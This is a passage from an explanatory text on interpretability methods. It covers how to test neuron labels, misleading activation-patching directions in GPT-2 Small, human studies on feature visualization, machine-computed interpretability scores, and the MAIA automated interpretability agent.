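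Another problem is that a researcher can rescue any label by broadening it after each failure. All nine sentences that Bolukbasi and colleagues print for neuron 221 contain a proper name, so someone could abandon "songs" and call it a proper-name neuron. The new label fits all three collections, but it was chosen to fit them, and it would also fit a vast number of sentences that may not activate the neuron.

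To test a label fairly, the researcher has to write it down first, then use it to predict activations for new inputs, including some for which it predicts no response. These inputs should preferably come from a different source. Comparing the label's predictions with those of a rival label makes the test more informative, because a vague label may do better than chance but worse than a simpler one.

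Blinding prevents labellers from adjusting their judgments to match the activations, but they can still disagree about what counts as a pattern. The number of patterns found per direction ranged from 0.56 to 1.6 across the six BERT annotators. Using several labellers and mixing in random sets, as Bolukbasi and colleagues did, helps because the random sets show how readily each person sees patterns.

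Researchers can also make the same picture from an untrained network. A picture that looks equally good without training can't show what the network learned. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) cites a well-known 2018 result by Adebayo and colleagues that a popular class of methods for highlighting important pixels was insensitive to whether the network had been trained. Beating an untrained network is only a minimum requirement, since the linear probes for disc colour in Othello met it and still did worse than a simple guess.

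### Interventions through a dormant pathway

A pattern that passes all these tests may still have no effect on the output. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) cites an experiment in which a linear probe could read the moral framing of a question from a language model's activations, but the framing had no measurable effect on the model's verdicts. Researchers therefore test for an effect by changing the activations along some direction. If the output changes as predicted, they tend to conclude that the model represents the property along that direction.

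Makelov and colleagues show that this conclusion can be wrong. They examine activation patching, which copies part of the activations from one run of a model into another. For a direction v of length 1, the patch is

h ← h + (v · h′ − v · h) v

where h is the activation vector in the current run and h′ the one in the other run.

Their simplest example is a network with three hidden units. For an input x, the hidden activations are (x, 0, x). The output is twice the second unit plus the third, so it equals x. Only the third unit passes the input to the output. The first varies with the input but isn't connected to the output, and the second is connected but dormant, because it is always zero.

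Patching activations from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1, along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, changes the hidden activations from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1) and the output to 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This direction therefore seems to be where the network stores its input, even though the patch leaves the unit that does this, the third, unchanged. The patch instead activates the dormant unit, using the difference between the two runs in the disconnected unit.

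The researchers then looked for the same effect in GPT-2 Small, in a task where the model must complete sentences such as "Then, Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to" with "Mary". Earlier work had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 pass on the position of the repeated name, which later heads use to pick the other name. The ordinary neurons in layer 8 seemed to contribute little.

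Makelov and colleagues used gradient descent to find the direction in those neurons' activations that best reversed the model's choice when patched, and did the same for the residual stream after layer 8. In the table, "preference removed" is the percentage reduction in the model's log-odds for the correct name over the wrong one. A value above 100 per cent means the patched model favours the wrong name on average.

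| Patched activations | Preference removed | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| All neurons in layer 8 | −8% | 0.0% |
| Best direction in those neurons | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Best direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

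Patching all the neurons slightly helped the model, but patching one direction in their activations removed almost half of its preference. The control is to remove the part of the direction that has no effect on later calculations and patch again. Doing so eliminated most of the patch's effect for the neurons but little of it for the residual stream, where Makelov and colleagues accept the direction as genuine. The 3,072 neurons feed into a vector of only 768 numbers, so at least three-quarters of the dimensions in their activations cannot affect the output.

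In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". Several of them had developed the search method that Makelov and colleagues used. In their own experiments, intervening on the neurons flipped 4 per cent of answers and intervening on the residual stream flipped 70 per cent, so the two teams disagree mainly about how to interpret the results.

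Wu and colleagues regard 4 per cent as a failure to find any relevant structure. They argue that the other measure exaggerates, since by that measure lowering a probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 removes about half the preference. The criticism is fair in general but doesn't fit this case, because the model typically favoured the correct name by about 33 to 1. Removing 46.7 per cent of the log-odds reduces that to about 6.5 to 1, which is a substantial effect even though the patch rarely changed the answer.

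Wu and colleagues also argue that the control rejects good directions. In the three-unit network, the third unit is the obvious correct direction. Removing its disconnected part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching along this vector gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5. However, the output drops only because the vector is left at its reduced length. Rescaling it to length 1, as the definition of patching requires, brings the output back to 5. But the misleading direction then passes the control too, because removing its disconnected part leaves a vector that points the same way as (0, 0.4, 0.2). The control therefore can't separate good from bad directions in this network. Wu and colleagues are right to doubt it as a general test, although their calculation doesn't establish the point.

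Wu and colleagues' most practical objection concerns a second experiment, on factual recall, in which Makelov and colleagues found each direction using a single pair of facts and evaluated it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues argue that a learned direction, like any trained model, needs many training examples and separate test examples. Otherwise it may only have been fitted to produce one particular answer.

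Both teams conclude that GPT-2 Small does not represent the position of the names in the neurons in layer 8. Wu and colleagues treat the misleading directions as part of the network's geometry, which is reasonable as long as nobody mistakes them for the model's normal mechanism.

*Whose Effect Is It?* points out that checking for unusually large activations can miss a patch that activates a dormant pathway, because the change along one direction is never larger than the whole difference between the two runs. A better safeguard is to patch the whole component as well. In GPT-2 Small, this shows that the direction in the neurons is misleading, since patching all of them had no such effect. It also raises a question about the direction that both teams accept, because patching that direction removed more of the model's preference than replacing the entire residual stream did. The search may have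 favoured a direction that exaggerates the effect of the names' position, even if the model does represent the position there.

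## Experiments on what people and models learn from the pictures

Two units can have the same visualizations and still behave differently, but this doesn't show how much a picture helps someone looking at an ordinary neuron. Measuring that requires testing people, and a group based mainly in Tübingen ran three studies that asked participants to predict how a neuron would respond.

### Choosing between two photographs

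*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested how well people could predict which images activate neurons in InceptionV1. Participants saw reference images that activated a neuron as strongly as possible, and others that activated it as little as possible. They then chose which of two new photographs, one from the top of the neuron's range and one from the bottom, would activate it strongly. The reference images were either feature visualizations or dataset examples, and in a control condition participants saw no reference images.

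With two possible answers, someone who guesses will be right half the time. The ten participants in the first experiment scored close to this chance level without reference images, 82 per cent with feature visualizations and 92 per cent with dataset examples. To see what these scores mean, suppose a participant knows the answer in a share k of the trials and guesses in the rest. Then

accuracy = k + (1 − k)/2

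so k = 2 × accuracy − 1. By this simple model, participants knew the answer in 64 per cent of trials with feature visualizations and 84 per cent with dataset examples. The photographs therefore removed more than half of the remaining guesses. Participants were also more confident with them, and about 3.7 seconds faster.

Borowski and colleagues had included the photographs as a simple baseline and were surprised that they did better than the optimised images. One objection is that photographs have an unfair advantage when the test images are photographs too. The researchers reply that people mainly want to know how networks respond to natural images. This is reasonable, but it means the test doesn't measure how well optimised images reveal oddities such as the combing in curve detectors, which would rarely help anyone choose between two photographs.

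The studies also tested two common beliefs, that interpreting feature visualizations requires expertise and that published examples are unusually clear. In a second experiment, with 23 participants, experts did no better than lay people. Participants did slightly better on neurons picked for their clarity than on random ones, but the difference was not significant. With so few participants, these results can rule out only large differences.

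The score for feature visualizations was also less stable than the score for photographs. In the condition of the second experiment that repeated the first, the score was only 72 per cent for feature visualizations, compared with 91 per cent for photographs. With a single reference image, the scores were 64 and 73 per cent respectively.

### Predicting the effect of an occlusion

Supporters of feature visualization could answer that its real advantage is causal, since an optimised image should contain only what activates the neuron. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) tested this by covering parts of photographs.

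The researchers took a photograph that strongly activated a neuron in InceptionV1 and made two copies, each partly covered by a 90-by-90-pixel grey or coloured square. They placed the square where it reduced the activation most in one copy and least in the other. Participants had to choose the copy that still activated the neuron more strongly. Someone who has learned that a neuron responds to a dog's eyes should expect covering the eyes to reduce the activation more than covering the fur.

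The participants were 323 crowd workers and two of the researchers. Each crowd worker saw only one kind of reference image. Besides feature visualizations and dataset examples, the researchers tested a mixture of the two and photographs blurred everywhere except at the patch that mattered most. The table gives the crowd workers' results alongside those of the first experiment by Borowski and colleagues.

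| Task | Reference images | Correct answers | Answers known, if the rest are guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the activating photograph | None | About 50% | About 0% |
| Choose the activating photograph | Feature visualizations | 82% | 64% |
| Choose the activating photograph | Dataset examples | 92% | 84% |
| Choose the less harmful occlusion | None | 60% | 20% |
| Choose the less harmful occlusion | Feature visualizations | 67% | 34% |
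| Choose the less harmful occlusion | Other kinds | 66–67% | 32–34% |

Participants beat chance on the occlusion task even without reference images, probably because they could guess that covering the main object would matter. Always keeping the main object visible scored 63 per cent, as did always covering the patch with less contrast. Participants scored 67 per cent with reference images, but comparing that score with chance would overstate how much the images helped.

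*Understanding AI from the Inside* avoids this mistake by defining an explanation's utility as the probability of a correct prediction with the explanation minus the probability without it. Feature visualizations had a utility of about 32 percentage points in the first task but only 7 in the second, where dataset examples did about as well.

The two researchers, who had designed the task, scored only 1 to 6 percentage points higher than the crowd workers, so carelessness among the workers doesn't explain the result. The blurred photographs are especially informative because they show which part of each reference image is important, yet they didn't improve accuracy. These findings are good evidence against the claim that optimised images give people a special understanding of what causes a neuron's response.

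The averages combine very different results for individual neurons. Participants did well on one that seemed to respond to yellow and black, but scored below chance on another. They also tended to do better when the effects of the two squares differed more. A square of fixed size can't always cover exactly the part of an image that matters, so the pictures might have helped more with a different intervention.

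### Larger models and weaker activations

Both studies used InceptionV1, for which Olah and others had developed feature visualization. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, repeated the photograph task on nine models to find out whether neurons in larger or newer networks are easier to understand. Those in larger networks might be easier because a larger network has more neurons and so may not need to store several features in each one.

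The models ranged in size from InceptionV1, with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. They included two versions of CLIP trained on 400 million images, and a ResNet-50 trained to resist small adversarial changes to its input. The researchers collected more than 130,000 responses on 767 neurons chosen largely at random, and 76,000 of those responses passed all quality checks.

Scale made little difference to participants' scores. With dataset examples, they scored about 80 per cent for every model, and most differences between models were not significant. They scored lower on ConvNeXt and the vision transformer than on InceptionV1. Dataset examples were more helpful than feature visualizations in every comparison, although the visualizations of the adversarially trained network were clearer than those of the ordinary ResNet-50.

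In the two CLIP models, neurons in later layers were easier to interpret than those in earlier layers, while most other models showed no such trend. Goh and colleagues had also found multimodal neurons in late layers.

The most important result came from a harder version of the task, run on two models. The researchers kept the same reference images but replaced the most extreme test photographs with ones nearer the middle of the neuron's range, starting at the 99th percentile of its activations. Accuracy fell sharply with dataset examples and almost to chance with feature visualizations. Some neurons that had seemed easy became hard, so a high score on the easy task was weak evidence that people understood a neuron more generally.

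People learn mainly to recognise the most extreme cases, which helps to explain how a convincing grid of top examples can still lead to a poor label. The drop in performance on weaker images seems fair, because activations tapered off smoothly, without a second peak that would have suggested a separate mode of behaviour.

### What the tasks leave out

In these experiments, the researchers choose the neuron, provide the pictures and offer two possible answers. Visual inspection in research is more open-ended. Olah found the high-low frequency detectors by comparing many neurons, and his team then used the weights to explain how the network computes them. A participant could choose the right photograph for each of these detectors without noticing that they form a family or learning how they work.

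Participants can also score high when a neuron's label is wrong. If a neuron responds to both cats and cars, a participant can match a new cat to the cats in the reference images and a new car to the cars, so even perfect accuracy would not show that the neuron has one meaning. The reference and test photographs also come from the same dataset, so these tasks would not reveal the problem Bolukbasi and colleagues found in BERT, where the same neuron seemed to mean different things in different collections of text.

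The experiments are good evidence about how well people can predict responses from pictures, but they don't measure how often pictures lead researchers to good hypotheses. Low scores therefore don't show that a picture is useless for research. Participants in the occlusion study took about 4 to 9 seconds per trial, whereas the OpenAI team spent months on ten curve neurons and followed their first impressions with other tests.

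### A score computed by machine

Testing every neuron with people would be expensive. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel estimated that testing the roughly 7,000 units they counted in InceptionV1 would take more than 200,000 responses and cost around $25,000. Even their partial comparison of nine models cost at least $12,000.

Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, replaced the participants with a program. It uses DreamSim, a model trained to judge how similar two images look to people. Let E⁺ be the dataset examples that activate a neuron most and E⁻ those that activate it least. For a test image q, the program calculates

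Δ(q) = average similarity to E⁺ − average similarity to E⁻

If q⁺ is the test image that activates the neuron strongly and q⁻ the one that doesn't, the program's probability of choosing correctly is

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−α[Δ(q⁺) − Δ(q⁻)]))

where α controls how confident the program is. When the two test images fit the examples equally well, the bracket is zero and p is 0.5, which is chance. The neuron's machine interpretability score is the average of p over 20 pairs of test images. The researchers set α, the only number they fitted, using 5 per cent of the neurons for which they had human results.

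The machine scores tracked the human ones closely. The correlation (where 1 is perfect) was 0.98 across models and 0.80 across individual neurons. Each neuron's human score was noisy because it came from only about 30 participants, and the researchers estimated that even a perfect predictor would reach a correlation of only about 0.82 across neurons.

In a more demanding test, the researchers used the machine scores to predict results that didn't exist yet. In both InceptionV1 and ResNet-50, they selected the 42 untested neurons with the highest scores and the 42 with the lowest, then tested 236 new participants on them. People did best on the neurons the program had rated easiest and worst on those it had rated hardest, with a correlation of 0.85 between the scores and people's performance.

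This success also casts doubt on what the human task measures. The program only compares the appearance of images and has no description of what the neuron detects. Yet it predicts human accuracy about as well as the noise allows, so participants may also be relying largely on overall resemblance. That would fit with Borowski and colleagues' admission that they were often surprised that participants had chosen the right image and didn't know why.

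"Interpretability" in this sense may therefore mean little more than that a neuron's strongest examples look alike and differ visibly from its weakest ones. An untrained ResNet-50 already scored above chance, apparently because many of its neurons responded to colour. Its score rose to about 0.93 after one pass through the training data, then declined as the network became more accurate. The researchers suggest that simple features form first and more complex ones replace them.

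The program scored more than 70 million units in 835 models. Average scores ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, and InceptionV1 scored highest. Models that classified ImageNet more accurately tended to score lower, with a correlation of −0.54. Layers that were wide relative to the rest of their model tended to score higher, as expected if extra neurons reduce the need to combine features. But wider layers may also differ in other ways, such as depth. In a small exploratory comparison, features from two kinds of sparse autoencoder scored no better overall than the original neurons.

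The researchers estimate that human testing on this scale would cost over a billion dollars. The rate they gave earlier for InceptionV1 implies about $250 million, which is still far from affordable. The occlusion study's 24,439 trials, including pilots, took more than 81 hours, or about 12 seconds each. At that pace, 200,000 responses for one network would take roughly 670 hours. The machine score replaces those hours with computing time, but neither method explains what a neuron does.

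### MAIA, an agent that tests its own labels

Other systems do try to produce explanations. In an early approach for language models, one model described a neuron in another, and the description was scored by how well a third model could use it to predict the neuron's activations. According to Bau Lab's *Automated Interpretability*, the descriptions improved slowly as the model writing them grew, but scored much worse as the model under study grew. The system also wrote each description in one step, so it could not test its first idea.

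Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues (2024), in *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent*, gave a model that opportunity. Their system, MAIA, uses GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can interpret both text and images, to write and run small programs. Take a neuron that might respond to bow ties. The investigation can proceed as follows:

1. MAIA usually starts by retrieving the 15 ImageNet photographs that activate the neuron most, with the most active regions highlighted. From these it forms a hypothesis.
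2. It writes prompts for an image generator, asking for a bow tie on a pet and another on a child, and measures the neuron's activation for each. If both activations are high, the type of wearer probably isn't what matters.
3. It edits an image to replace the bow tie with a plain shirt. If the hypothesis is right, the activation should fall.
4. If the results are confusing, it can ask a fresh copy of GPT-4V to describe the highlighted regions. This copy doesn't know the hypothesis, so it is less likely to see what MAIA expects.
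5. MAIA revises the hypothesis, runs more tests if necessary, and finally writes a description and a short label.

MAIA automates several steps from the work on curve detectors, including dataset examples, synthetic stimuli and a form of blind labelling. Removing either the dataset examples or the generated images made its labels less accurate. A better image generator improved them, so the tools partly limited the system.

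### MAIA's labels against human labels

The researchers first tested MAIA on 100 neurons from each of three vision models. They compared its labels with those of MILAN, an older system that only looks at dataset examples, and with those of eight interpretability researchers who used the same tools as MAIA. GPT-4 turned the labels into prompts for images that should activate each neuron and for neutral images that shouldn't. A good label should produce a large difference between the two. These are the average activations for two of the models:

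| Model | Source of label | Images that should activate the neuron | Neutral images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | MILAN | 2.99 | 1.42 |
| ResNet-152 | MAIA | 3.50 | 1.33 |
| ResNet-152 | Human experts | 4.15 | 1.34 |
| CLIP | MILAN | 2.79 | 1.74 |
| CLIP | MAIA | 3.41 | 1.75 |
| CLIP | Human experts | 3.29 | 1.89 |

MAIA did better than MILAN on both models and came close to the experts. The comparison with the experts is rough because they labelled only a quarter of the neurons. Using GPT-4 to interpret the labels could also favour MAIA, which is built on a closely related model.

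MAIA's labels predicted activations less well in early layers, which the overall averages don't show. In the first group of blocks in ResNet-152, images that matched MAIA's label produced an average activation of 0.78, compared with 0.69 for neutral images. In the last group, the values were 7.10 and 1.74. The experts also struggled in the early layers, where images that matched their labels sometimes activated the neurons less than neutral images did. Short verbal labels may describe early neurons poorly, and tuning curves have worked better for them.

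Nobody knows the correct answer for what a real neuron responds to, so Rott Shaham and colleagues also built 85 artificial neurons from a program that detects named objects. This way, they knew exactly what each one responded to. Some responded to one concept, some to either of two, and others to one concept only when another was present, such as a dog with a leash. Human judges saw the correct answer and chose which of two labels matched it better.

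The judges preferred MAIA's labels to MILAN's in 73 per cent of comparisons and to the experts' in 53 per cent, where 50 per cent would mean no preference. They preferred the experts' labels to MILAN's in 83 per cent. MAIA's small advantage over the experts is not convincing evidence that its labels were better, since the experts' labels beat MILAN's by more than MAIA's did. These neurons were limited to simple concepts that the program could detect, so they were probably easier to describe than many real neurons.

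Another experiment tested whether MAIA's judgments were useful. The researchers trained a network on computer-generated images of four dog breeds, with each breed usually shown against a particular background. They then tested the network on images with the backgrounds switched. MAIA examined 50 informative neurons and selected 22 that seemed to respond to a breed regardless of the background.

A classifier using only those 22 neurons was 83.7 per cent accurate, compared with 73.1 per cent for the original network. A standard statistical method that picked 22 neurons from the same biased data reached 75.7 per cent, so using fewer neurons doesn't explain most of the gain. The same method reached 86.5 per cent with balanced data, which MAIA did not have. MAIA's gain in accuracy is stronger evidence than agreement between labels, because a wrong judgment about a neuron would tend to make the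 classifier worse.

MAIA still needed supervision. It sometimes drew conclusions from a few images or favoured evidence for its first hypothesis, as people also do. The image editor also sometimes failed to make the requested change. If the request is for a horse with antelope horns and the editor produces an ordinary horse, a weak response to that image is not evidence about the effect of horns.

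### Later agents

These results come from a 2023 model, so they are a poor guide to what newer agents can do. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) presents SAIA, which builds on MAIA's software and can use a newer model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. SAIA can split an experiment into several programs and reuse the results of earlier ones. *AnyBottle* (2026) uses a version of MAIA, with models small enough to run locally, to label visual concepts, including sparse autoencoder features. The agent is instructed to reach a conclusion after 25 rounds to limit the work.

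Automatic tests of labels become more important as these systems produce more labels than people can check. One common test asks a model to rate how well each token in a text fits a description. Any automatic scorer may rely on patterns in the test data instead of the description, including one that scores image labels like those from *AnyBottle* and SAIA. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) examines such shortcuts in the data for token-rating tests. A simple control is to swap in the description of a different neuron. If the score barely changes, it is weak evidence of how well the original description fits.

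The agents' tools also limit what they can discover. MAIA, SAIA and the version in *AnyBottle* can retrieve images, create or edit them, and measure a unit's response. These tools can support claims about what a unit responds to and, with enough counterexamples, how selective it is. To find a mechanism like the one behind induction heads, an agent would also need to choose which components to study, read the weights between them, and intervene inside the network. Rott Shaham and colleagues designed MAIA so that others could add such tools, but in their own experiments it changes only the input image.
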